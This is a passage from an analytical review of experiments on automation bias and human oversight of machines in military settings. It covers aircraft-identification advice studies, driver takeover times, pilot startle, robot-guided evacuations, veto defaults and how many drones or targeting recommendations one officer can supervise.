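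The estimated chance that people would change an answer after AI advice rose and then fell as their knowledge and experience of AI increased. It was 20% for people with the least, 25% for people with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They interpret the result to mean that novices distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and people with more knowledge come closest to trusting it the right amount.

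The curve alone does not establish this, because it includes every change of answer after AI advice, even from wrong to right. The people at the peak may have been the most biased, or just the most willing to take good advice. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, and anyone who is guessing should follow a well-tested algorithm's advice.

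Another of Horowitz and Kahn's results supports their reading better. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changed answers that were improvements rose from about 50% for those with the least AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most. Since the advice was right about half the time, the 50% figure means that good and bad advice swayed the least informed people about equally. People who knew more about AI were better at judging when to listen, but that knowledge may not be the cause, since they may also be better at aircraft puzzles.

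People changed their answers most often for the human analyst when the adviser was extensively tested, but more often for the algorithm when the adviser was still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect an untrained person to make more mistakes than an algorithm that is still being tested.

### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025, three years after the public survey, cadets at the United States Military Academy took part in the same experiment. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could reveal the answer, the public sample followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias.

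The percentages look low partly because they appear to be shares of all easy trials with AI advice, including the half in which the advice was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. Each person had ten trials, five of them easy, and about 45% of trials came with AI advice. That makes about 1,580 easy trials with AI advice for the public sample and 520 for the cadets, close to the paper's totals of 1,592 and 516. Kahn and colleagues' statistical model, which uses only trials with wrong advice, estimates the rates at 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. These rates are about twice the earlier percentages, while the cadets' advantage is about the same.

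A more serious problem is that the paper's figures for algorithm aversion almost certainly include people who had the right answer from the start, received advice that agreed with it, and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues report that 45.1% of the public and 44.4% of the cadets rejected correct advice, and conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad. The counts behind these figures are 718 and 229, but only about 796 of the public's trials and 258 of the cadets' had correct advice, so people "rejected" it about 90% of the time. If these were all people turning down a correction, about nine in ten first answers on those trials must have been wrong. That isn't credible for a choice between two options, least of all for cadets who got 77% of their practice rounds right.

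If so, the similar rates in the two groups mainly reflect the fact that about half the advice was correct. They do not show that cadets are as averse to algorithms as civilians, or that aversion is more common than automation bias in either group. Kahn and colleagues caution that the measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

The finding on wrong advice is better supported, though the reason for it is unclear. The cadets got 77% of practice rounds right, against 52% for the public sample, and people who know they can recognise an enemy aircraft have good reason to stick to their answers. A difference between the groups remains after adjusting for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill, so skill may still explain part of it.

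The groups also differed in ways unrelated to the army. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI tools became far more familiar in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because recognising aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, but they accept that it explains some of the cadets' greater knowledge of AI. The cadets all came from one academy, where fewer than half of those invited took part, while the public sample came from nine countries. Military education may well have helped, but showing that would require a trial of training.

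The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, whereas the description made almost no difference to the public sample. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but it had no benefit in this experiment because Kahn and colleagues had made both kinds of adviser equally likely to be wrong.

### Putting the rates on one scale

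The rates in these experiments range from 3.9% to 67.3%, largely because they use different denominators. The last column of the table gives a common measure, the share of correct first answers that people changed after wrong advice. For Kahn and colleagues' two samples, the lower figure assumes that every first answer was correct, and the higher one assumes that people were correct as often as they were in practice.

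| Experiment | Published rate | Share of what | Right answers given up after wrong advice (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues, undergraduates | 58.3% | Trials in which the robot disagreed | 53% |
| Holbrook and colleagues, online adults | 67.3% | Trials in which the robot disagreed | 70% |
| Horowitz and Kahn, adults in nine countries | 23% | All trials with advice, from a human or an AI | Unknown |
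| Kahn and colleagues, young public sample | 9.0% | Easy trials with AI advice, right or wrong | 18–35% |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | 3.9% | Easy trials with AI advice, right or wrong | 8–10% |

The 23% for Horowitz and Kahn's full sample is the average rate at which participants changed an answer. The advisers were right or wrong at random, so they would have contradicted a participant about half the time, however accurate she was. If hardly anyone changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, people changed their answers in up to 46% of disagreements, which is much closer to the rates in the drone experiments.

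The cadets still gave up a smaller share of their right answers than the drone operators did, perhaps one in ten compared with more than half. The cadets' figure comes from rounds in which the picture held enough information to answer the question. The drone operators had to rely on their memory of a symbol shown for two-thirds of a second, and Holbrook and colleagues had adjusted the task to leave them unsure. In both of the Holbrook experiments, people who kept their first answers when the robot disagreed had been more confident in those answers than people who changed theirs, by about 17 points out of 100. The cadets were also more skilled, and had learned from feedback in practice how well they could do.

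### Trainee officers who ignored the labels

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people could watch the target for themselves. Eighty-one trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy took part in 2024, each playing the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon protecting soldiers on foot. In each of 12 short video clips, a stranger appeared and produced a weapon or a harmless object. The trainees could shoot or hold fire, and their orders required positive identification of hostile intent. Two-thirds of the clips carried text labels like those of object-recognition software, and half of the labels were wrong.

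The labels had no significant effect. In the first round, the 54 trainees decided correctly in 78.6% of clips with correct labels and 75.9% of those with wrong ones. The researchers suspected that the trainees could see too well to need help, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 trainees. This group did slightly better with wrong labels (72.2%) than with correct ones (69.4%). The samples were so small that the labels could have changed one decision in 20 without the researchers detecting it. If we treat every decision as independent, the margin of error on the difference is about eight percentage points in the first round and 12 in the second.

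Ignoring the labels was sensible because they were wrong half the time and so gave no useful information. Holbrook and colleagues' robot was equally useless, yet its partners followed it in most disagreements. The trainees could see the stranger and notice when the software was wrong, and many said they stopped trusting it after the first mistake they caught. The comparison is limited because the robot gave its answer after participants had committed to theirs, and it told them that it disagreed, whereas the labels were on the screen from the start.

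Distrust of the software did harm in some clips. In one series, the stranger carried either a rifle or an oddly shaped camera. When he wore military clothing and carried the camera, and clear footage had a wrong label, a trainee had only about a 32% chance of correctly holding fire, according to the researchers' model. In blurred footage, the chance was about 20%. A correct label made no significant difference, so it did not reliably protect the stranger. These figures suggest that the trainees shot too readily, although Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe them as hesitant to shoot.

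### What soldiers say about AI

Soldiers' answers to questions about AI may not reliably predict how they will use it. After each clip, the Australian trainees said how the label had affected them. For blurred footage, they reported a negative effect on their decision in 45.2% of responses to wrong labels and a positive effect in 37.7% of responses to correct labels. Their actual decisions showed no such pattern. The trainees also remained highly confident when they were wrong, even with blurred footage. They may have mistaken how a label made them feel for an effect on their decisions.

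More of the West Point cadets than of the public sample found AI exciting and expected benefits from it, but more also considered it dangerous. Cadets who disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans outnumbered those who agreed by about seven percentage points, while in the public sample those who agreed were ahead by about 27 points. These answers fit the cadets' greater caution in the experiment. However, the two groups scored almost the same on Kahn and colleagues' overall index of trust in AI, at 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public, and a person's score on that index did not predict whether they would follow wrong advice.

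Paul Lushenko, writing alone and with Robert Sparrow, has surveyed attitudes among American cadets and other military personnel. Kahn and colleagues summarise these surveys as showing that some military samples trust AI in theory but hold a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". Such findings can help a force decide which systems to buy or judge how much supervision its officers will accept. They are much weaker evidence of what an officer with ten seconds to decide will do, because she could sincerely favour strict oversight and still accept every symbol on her screen.

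### From short tasks to real strikes

Comparisons within an experiment are more likely to hold for real strikes than its percentages are. Officers, like other people, probably resist bad advice better when they can see the target for themselves. But a commander can't infer from these experiments that his officers will give up 10% of their right answers, or 70%, because those numbers depend on how visible the target was, how skilled the participants were, and how often the experimenters made the machine give wrong advice.

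Advice in these studies was wrong about half the time, and an army would not knowingly field software that unreliable. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. The Australian trainees learned to ignore their software within 12 clips because they noticed its mistakes. An officer whose software errs once a month would not learn this, and might follow the one wrong symbol more readily than any of the trainees would have.

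Feedback in war may be more like that in the drone experiments than in the practice rounds. A crew may never learn who was in a building it destroyed, and if nobody recognises that a strike was wrong, it doesn't reduce trust in the software. Tiredness could add to the problem. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues point out that their clips lasted about 20 seconds, while real battlefield situations can last hours.

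Nobody died in any of these tasks, and it is hard to say how having real lives at stake would change the results. An officer might check the side window more carefully, or she might be keener to let a machine share the blame. Holbrook and colleagues' participants reported taking the simulation seriously, but the researchers say that it was not particularly stressful and that the task did not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats. The tasks also had a right answer, but there may not be one for decisions such as how many bystander deaths a target justifies.

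The drone and aircraft tasks also required an active choice on every trial. Participants answered, received the advice, and then had to answer again. This design can reveal commission errors but not omission errors, because either the machine always gave advice or, as in the aircraft experiments' control rounds, participants could not revise their answers. The Australian trainees could do nothing, but that meant holding fire and sparing the stranger. None of the lethal tasks involved a weapon that would fire unless someone stopped it.

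## Simulator studies of late or missing intervention

A supervisor on the loop has to interrupt something that is already happening. Aviation and car researchers study this by letting a machine run well for a while and then making it fail. A person who does not step in may have missed the failure or noticed it too late. She may have noticed it in time but not known what to do, chosen to wait, or frozen. Most experiments record only whether and when she acted, so researchers have to infer the reason from the design of the task.

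### Missed failures and lost awareness

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simple simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered by hand, managed the fuel, and had to catch any malfunctions that an automated monitoring routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a low or a high level, for some participants and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

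After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at detecting an automated routine's failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently in both conditions. The participants who missed failures were therefore probably able to see them but were looking elsewhere, as the attention theory predicts.

The study compared constant with varying reliability, so it doesn't directly show that people supervise a better machine less well. The result is still a bad sign for weapons crews, because armies want software that performs steadily, and 20 minutes is a small part of a shift.

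Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied what happens after a person knows that the machine has failed. Their participants did a navigation task with an expert system that then stopped working. People who had a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to make decisions on their own, because they first had to work out what was going on. How much awareness they lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris think people most likely lost awareness because they went from actively working on the problem to passively receiving answers.

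### Taking back control of a car

Most of the recent evidence comes from cars. Some automated cars drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle, and then signal the driver to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on how long this takes. They measure takeover time from the car's signal to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the steering wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

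In a cited analysis of 520 takeover cases, average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. That mean is a poor guide to how much time to allow, because a minority of drivers take far longer than the rest. If nine drivers take two seconds each and a tenth takes nine seconds, the average is 2.7 seconds, but a three-second limit would leave the tenth driver six seconds short.

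Drivers also need time after they first touch the controls. Among studies that recommended a total time to allow, Liang and colleagues calculate that drivers made their first deliberate input after an average of 2.65 seconds, and the recommended time left a further 6 seconds before the car reached the limit of what it could handle. Many experiments allow seven seconds in total, which some researchers consider too short for drivers to understand the situation. Allowing much more time can also do harm, because drivers may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm.

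Some cars give far less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real vehicles in situations that made them drift out of their lanes. One requested a takeover an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. Both are about a fifth of the average time drivers need to respond. A driver who relied on the request would almost certainly respond too late, but a crash report could still list her as having failed to intervene.

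Drivers can also look at a hazard in time and still act late. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports a simulator study of cars that steer themselves but need constant supervision. When the car was driving, people made their first manoeuvre later and came closer to a collision than when they drove themselves. There was little evidence that they looked at the hazard later, as the timing of their first look differed significantly for only one kind of event, and the researchers suspect that difference was due to chance.

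*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers used highly reliable automation. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. The drivers had been told about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking straight at the object.

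The researchers attribute this to the drivers not understanding that they needed to act. The drivers expected the car to deal with the object, so they may have been waiting for it to brake. A few might have decided that a garbage bag was not worth swerving for. In either case, a camera that checks whether a supervisor is looking at the screen would not have detected the problem. A later analysis of 54 of the drivers, *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019), tried to predict who would crash from their behavior earlier in the drive. If that works reliably, commanders could in principle identify a disengaged supervisor before anything goes wrong.

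Some people may also be less suited to taking over than others. *Highly automated driving*, a study of mental abilities and takeovers, found that success depended mainly on working memory. Drivers who were better at inhibiting their responses were more likely to crash. They may have held back when they should have acted, although a single study can't establish this. If so, the self-control that keeps a soldier from shooting too soon might also make her slower to stop a machine that is about to shoot.

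### Startled pilots

Researchers have tried to separate the effects of startle and surprise on pilots. Startle is a reaction to something sudden and threatening, while surprise is a reaction to something unexpected and hard to explain. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, put 26 professional pilots in a moving simulator of a small twin-propeller aircraft. Each flew eight short flights alone. In one, lightning struck with a flash and a clap of thunder. In another, heavy cargo broke loose and slid towards the tail, pitching the nose violently upwards. Two of the flights were uneventful.

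For 28 seconds after each event, the pilots heard ten numbers and had to click a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. They then rated how startled and how surprised they had been. Pilots who reported being more startled responded more slowly, but surprise was not significantly associated with response speed.

The clicking task measures how quickly a pilot can process something else during an emergency, not whether she deals with the emergency. Chen and colleagues told the pilots to put flying first, so slower clicks may partly reflect sensible priorities. The reaction times also exclude numbers that a pilot did not respond to. If a pilot had frozen for five seconds, her missing clicks would have lowered her accuracy score but not lengthened her average reaction time.

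Surprise looks more harmful when researchers measure the response to the emergency. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects* (2023) describes a study in which Casner and co-authors tested 18 pilots on a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded more slowly, and carried out the procedures less well, when they did not expect the event. The review notes that startle could also have contributed, since nobody took physiological measurements that might have ruled it out. In both studies, the pilots were already flying the aircraft, so they had less to do before they could respond than someone who has only been watching a screen.

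### Following a robot through smoke

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, tested whether people would stop following a robot they had seen fail. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led volunteers, most of them students, to a conference room to fill in a survey. For some, it first went to the wrong room and drove in circles. While the volunteers worked behind a closed door, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they came out, the robot pointed to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had entered through.

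All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it perform badly minutes earlier. Thirteen is a small sample, but if fewer than about 79% of similar people would follow a robot they had just seen perform badly, the chance of all 13 doing so would be less than 5%.

The researchers then tested other kinds of robot failure on more people. R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) quotes Robinette's totals for all 42 participants: 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions, and three left by the marked exit. Everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, so the five who did not must have been among the other 16. In one of the extra tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

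The two participants who stayed beside the robot most resemble supervisors who do nothing. Robinette's description suggests that they chose to wait, but an observer could not have ruled out, from their behaviour alone, that they had frozen.

Following the robot in the main experiment could have been reasonable, because the smoke was in the hallway through which people had entered and a machine built for fires might lead them to a better way out. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations that the researchers considered. Participants may have felt they were in no real danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow to complete the experiment. These explanations would matter less for the dark room, where the robot's mistake was visible, but few people took part in that test.

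Only a mistake during the emergency itself made some people stop following. The Australian trainees likewise stopped trusting their software when they noticed its mistakes in the task at hand. An error an officer has just seen might therefore make her more cautious than a bad record from last month's exercise.

Results also vary widely between settings. Georgia Tech notes that in simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes an evacuation experiment in which about 12% of people followed a physical robot's guidance. It was the only such experiment Wagner knew of outside his own group's work. Wagner, who also worked on the 2016 study, warns that researchers can't assume laboratory results will show how people behave in a real emergency.

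### Freezing is rarely what researchers measure

The studies above mostly measured something other than freezing, in which sudden stress alone keeps a person from acting.

| Study | What researchers recorded | Kind of inaction | Could freezing explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Failures that people detected | Not noticing | Unlikely, as nothing sudden happened |
| Endsley and Kiris | Time to decide after the system failed | Not knowing what to do at first | Possibly, but poor awareness fits better |
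| Liang and colleagues | Time to the driver's first deliberate input | Acting late, for any reason | In some slow cases |
| *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* | First look and first manoeuvre | Acting late after looking in time | In some cases |
| *Automation Expectation Mismatch* | Crashes with eyes on the object | Not realising the need to act, or waiting | In some cases |
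| Chen and colleagues | Clicks after a startling event | Slower thinking | Reaction times leave out missing clicks |
| Casner and co-authors | Response time and handling of the emergency | Noticing late, or slow to know what to do | Possibly |
| Robinette and colleagues | Where people went | Waiting, in two cases | Possibly, in those two cases |

Physiologists measure freezing as a bodily state in which the heart slows and the person becomes still. In *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight*, 54 police recruits faced an on-screen opponent who drew either a gun or a phone, and they had to shoot only if it was a gun. On some trials, a wrong or slow response brought an electric shock. The researchers recorded the recruits' heart rates and used a platform under their feet to measure how much they swayed.

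This kind of freezing may help people act. *Freeze for action*, a review, describes an experiment by Gladwin and co-authors in which people under threat of shock froze more when they were armed than when they were unarmed and helpless. In a follow-up, people with stronger activity during freezing in a midbrain region involved in defensive reactions then responded faster. A slow heartbeat and a still body would therefore not prove that an officer was unable to press the key, because she might be preparing to press it.

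To show that supervisors freeze, researchers would need to combine these methods. They would have to confirm that the officer had seen the error and knew how to stop the weapon, give her enough time to act, and record both her physical reaction and her failure to intervene. The recruits in the shooting task had no machine to supervise, and the automation studies didn't make all of these checks. Supervisors probably do freeze, but we can't reliably estimate how often from these experiments.

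### Does a short veto make people passive?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons especially object to systems that select a target and give a person a few seconds to veto the attack. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, a prominent campaigner, argues that a short veto period would reinforce automation bias and leave no room for doubt or deliberation. In this view, a supervisor who is unsure and doesn't veto the attack lets it go ahead, even though the law presumes that anyone whose status is in doubt is a civilian.

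This argument combines the short time with the default, and an experiment should separate them. Ten seconds is also a short time to approve an attack. If researchers compared an unhurried approval with a ten-second veto, they could not tell whether the time limit or the default had caused any difference.

The default can also cause more deaths without making anyone more passive. Suppose the software proposes 100 targets, of which ten are wrong. The officer checks 60 and judges them all correctly, but runs out of time for the other 40, which include four of the wrong ones. If the weapon attacks only with her approval, it attacks none of those 40, which spares the four wrong targets but lets 36 real enemies through. If it attacks unless she vetoes, it attacks all 40, including the four wrong targets, even though she was just as attentive.

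Researchers would have to find that she checked fewer than 60 targets under the veto to show that it had made her passive. She might well check fewer, since doing nothing is easier when the weapon will attack without her approval. But approving targets can also become a habit. If she approves all 100 without looking, the weapon makes ten wrongful attacks, more than under the veto in this example.

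Endsley and Kiris's finding indirectly supports the campaigners, because people in their experiment lost awareness when they became passive, and a veto usually leaves a person less to do than an approval. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored levels of control between fully manual and fully automatic, partly as a way to keep operators involved. But *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012) found that only a few studies had systematically examined how the degree of automation affects performance, and that their results were mixed.

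None of these experiments involved a decision to kill, so the claim that a short veto window makes people passive about lethal attacks is a plausible extrapolation from other tasks. No experiment is needed to show that the default decides what happens when people run out of time, and this may be the stronger objection to a veto. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) describes a study in which experts from military operations, philosophy and engineering agreed that systems and operators need moral sensitivity but disagreed about how much a machine should do on its own initiative.

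### From cars and cockpits to weapons

The times measured in cars don't carry over directly to weapons. A driver usually only has to brake or steer away from something she can see. An air-defence officer has to decide whether a symbol is wrong, and she may have a minute to do it, as the Patriot crew did in 2003. Pressing the key would take very little of that time. The more general lesson is that a time limit based on the average person will be too short for many others, and that the first reaction is only the start of an intervention.

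Weapons crews train far more than ordinary drivers, which should help them know what to do but might not help as much with unexpected events. Stalls and engine failures are standard parts of pilot training, yet the pilots in Casner's study handled them less well when they came without warning. An officer who has practised stopping the weapon only when she knew a fault was coming may have the same difficulty.

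Officers supervising weapons get different feedback from drivers, which could make them reluctant to step in. A driver who brakes for no reason finds out within seconds, usually with little harm done. An officer who wrongly stops an interception finds out when the missile lands, but if she wrongly lets the weapon fire, she may find out days later or not at all. Over time, she would see more of the harm done by stopping the weapon than by letting it fire, even if both kinds of harm were equally common.

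A driver can take over a car on a mere suspicion, because taking over is nearly always the safer choice when in doubt. An officer supervising a defensive weapon needs a better reason to intervene, since stopping it can get the people it protects killed, and finding that reason takes time. Driving-simulator results may therefore underestimate how often weapons supervisors would hesitate. However, real stakes may keep supervisors more attentive than drivers in a simulator.

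## Studies of one person supervising many machines or decisions

So far, the officer has watched one system and judged one object at a time. If her commanders give her ten drones, or software that proposes two targets a minute, she may check each case she gets to as well as before and still miss most of the errors, because they are in cases she never gets to.

### How many machines one person can manage

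Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot goes on working acceptably after its user stops attending to it. Interaction effort (IE) is, roughly, the time each intervention takes. Fan-out (FO) is then

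FO = (IE + NT) / IE

If a surveillance drone needs one minute of an officer's attention and can then work alone for nine minutes (its "neglect time"), the officer can manage ten drones. A car needs almost constant steering, so its neglect time is close to zero and a driver can manage only one.

The formula somewhat overestimates how many drones one person can manage, because each intervention takes longer as the fleet grows. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* divides an intervention into four parts: deciding which robot needs attention, recalling what it was doing, working out what it should do next, and giving the command. The first two should take longer with more robots. If each intervention takes the officer one minute plus three seconds for every drone in her fleet, she can manage seven drones instead of ten.

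Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by placing a simulated robot at random and timing how long it made progress. The figures were too high, since people in practice stepped in earlier than they had to, either because they saw a dead end coming or because they didn't trust the robot to get round an obstacle. Olsen and Wood switched to measuring how long robots stayed active between commands in actual use, so fan-out depends partly on the user's trust. A complacent officer who left her drones alone for an hour could have a very high fan-out if they kept moving.

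This is a serious problem for weapons. The robots in Olsen and Wood's example stop when they are stuck, so neglecting them only wastes time. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can approach its target quickly while heading into a dead end, and so appear effective. A drone flying fast towards the wrong building would look effective until it struck. For a weapon, neglect time would have to mean how long it can run before it does something its supervisor should have stopped, and nobody can work that out from its rate of progress.

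An average also doesn't show how often several machines need attention at once. If each of ten drones needs the officer 10% of the time, independently of the others, then when one needs her there is a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine does too (1 − 0.9⁹). A robot that has stopped can wait until she is free, but a weapon that fires unless she stops it could fire while she is dealing with another.

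### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The best field evidence comes from OFFSET, a programme on swarm tactics run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. They studied the programme's final exercise, held in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, an American army base. A commander wearing a virtual-reality headset sent small drones and ground robots to find and secure a high-value target in the town. The two people who took turns as commander had both helped to develop the system. Adams and colleagues collected data on 12 shifts, four of which used only simulated vehicles because of rain.

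Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and the noise in the room. Every five seconds, an algorithm turned these into a workload score out of 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. About 3% of the scores (377 of 12,181) reached that level, and the longest continuous overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. No score was low enough to count as underload, so the commanders never had too little to do, unlike Bainbridge's operators.

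The score leaves out much of what matters to a supervisor. The headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used an average visual workload from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. Having far too much to look at would therefore not have directly raised the commander's score. Stress seems to have raised scores through heart rate and breathing. On the day that distinguished visitors watched, 16% of the scores in the first 35 minutes showed overload, compared with about 5% after most of the visitors had left. The commander sent out 74 physical vehicles in those 35 minutes and later, with simulated ones added, 103 different vehicles.

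Technical failures may have burdened commanders more than the number of vehicles did. The longest overload came on a day when the communications network kept failing and the commander was struggling to give orders to 30 simulated vehicles. One commander felt most stretched when picking each vehicle for a task by hand because the software could not be trusted to choose. The same commander recalled times when the display lagged at least half a minute behind events: "We were flying blind." A person may be able to direct a hundred vehicles while the automation works, but far fewer when it fails.

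The commander decided when to launch each phase of a prepared plan, which buildings to search, which vehicles to recall and how to free those that got stuck. Software planned the routes and usually chose the vehicles. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it. Other people helped by changing batteries and watching for danger to the crew, and a team leader passed on instructions. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team that divided the human work into five roles. Its commander followed events on the software without directly commanding the swarm, while an operator turned the plan into tactics and an engineer monitored the network and the condition of the vehicles.

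Printed tags that the vehicles' cameras could read easily stood in for fighters, civilians and bombs, so nobody in the exercise had to judge whether a person was a legitimate target. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that had to recognise real objects might make more mistakes and so add to the commander's workload. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises but found it of little use outdoors because of poor pictures and limited bandwidth. A commander who saw an icon marked "hostile" would probably have had no good way to check it. Although the exercise is good evidence that one trained person can launch and redirect a hundred vehicles, it provides hardly any evidence that the same person could catch a wrong attack by one of them.

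*Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team in another DARPA contest, held underground, that had planned for very little human involvement. At the team's first field event, its only supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes misidentified objects or reported them in the wrong place. But the supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew, until the team improved the interface.

### When the swarm suddenly grows

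A supervisor of many machines may also have to cope with sudden changes in their number. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours to 34 people recruited online. One drone vanished partway through each clip. Participants reported its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7. The swarm had between 4 and 24 drones, and its size could change from one clip to the next.

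Adding or removing two drones made little difference to accuracy. People were less accurate after the swarm grew by eight or more drones than when its size had stayed the same, and slightly more accurate after it shrank by that much. After a small decrease, people tended to report more effort than usual for the new size, as if some of the earlier strain had remained. After a small increase, they reported the usual effort for the new size or less.

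Hunt and colleagues had predicted that larger jumps would shift workload further from its usual level, but the shifts shrank as the jumps grew. They suggest that a big change resets the person's mental state, and they count the result as support for their hypothesis, although it is nearly the opposite of what they had predicted. The samples were small (16 people in one study and 18 in the other), and the paper describes patterns in graphs without reporting statistical tests. Of these results, the fall in accuracy after a big increase would matter most to an air-defence crew, since a raid may grow from two objects to 20 within seconds. That finding needs repeating with trained people and a harder task than naming a colour.

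### Checking 120 recommendations an hour

Supervising many decisions raises the same problem as supervising many machines, and wartime accounts of the pace of targeting in Gaza and Iran have given it practical importance. Suppose software sends an officer 120 recommendations an hour, of which 5%, or six, are wrong, and a proper check takes three minutes. Checking them all would take six officers, and she can check only 20. If she picks those 20 at random and judges each one correctly, she finds on average one of the six errors, and in about one hour in three she finds none.

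A supervisor can do much better if the software marks the cases where its confidence is lowest, but only if those are the cases it is more likely to get wrong.

| What she checks in an hour | Errors found, on average | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 at random | 1 | 5 |
| 20 flagged cases that include four of the errors | 4 | 2 |
| 20 out of 40 flagged cases that include five of the errors | 2.5 | 3.5 |
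| 20 flagged cases that include none of the errors | 0 | 6 |
| 15 of the 20 flagged cases in the second row, and five unflagged ones at random | 3.1 | 2.9 |

Adding flags can reduce the number of errors the officer finds. With 40 flags instead of 20, the software marks more of the errors, but she has time to check only half of its flags and finds fewer errors. Flags are worse than having none if the software reports high confidence whenever it is wrong, as it might with a kind of aircraft missing from its training data, because she would then spend the whole hour on cases that were fine.

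In the last row of the table, she replaces five flagged checks with random checks of unflagged cases. She catches almost one fewer error an hour, but can test whether the unflagged cases are as safe as they seem. If a new fault made 10% of them wrong, five random checks would have a 41% chance of revealing at least one error within an hour, and an 88% chance over a four-hour shift. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between overseeing single outputs in real time and monitoring a system's results in aggregate so that somebody can redesign or retrain it. The random checks are valuable for aggregate monitoring, though they do little for the targets in front of her.

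She might instead give every recommendation 30 seconds. This would beat 20 random checks if she caught more than one error in six at that speed, although she might also reject more good recommendations. People seem drawn to this approach even when it works badly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave four groups of three people, with backgrounds in psychology or computer science, 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check them all, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases, but they also felt better about choosing answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. An officer who chose the easy and enjoyable checks might stay motivated but miss the dangerous cases.

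A report that "an officer reviewed the recommendations" would be true under all of these arrangements. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. In this example, the officer could be blamed for five errors an hour that she had no time to find.

### Rare errors and frequent alarms

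A check can fail even when the officer has time for it. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one. When only one picture in a hundred did, they missed 30%, because people who seldom find anything learn to stop looking sooner.

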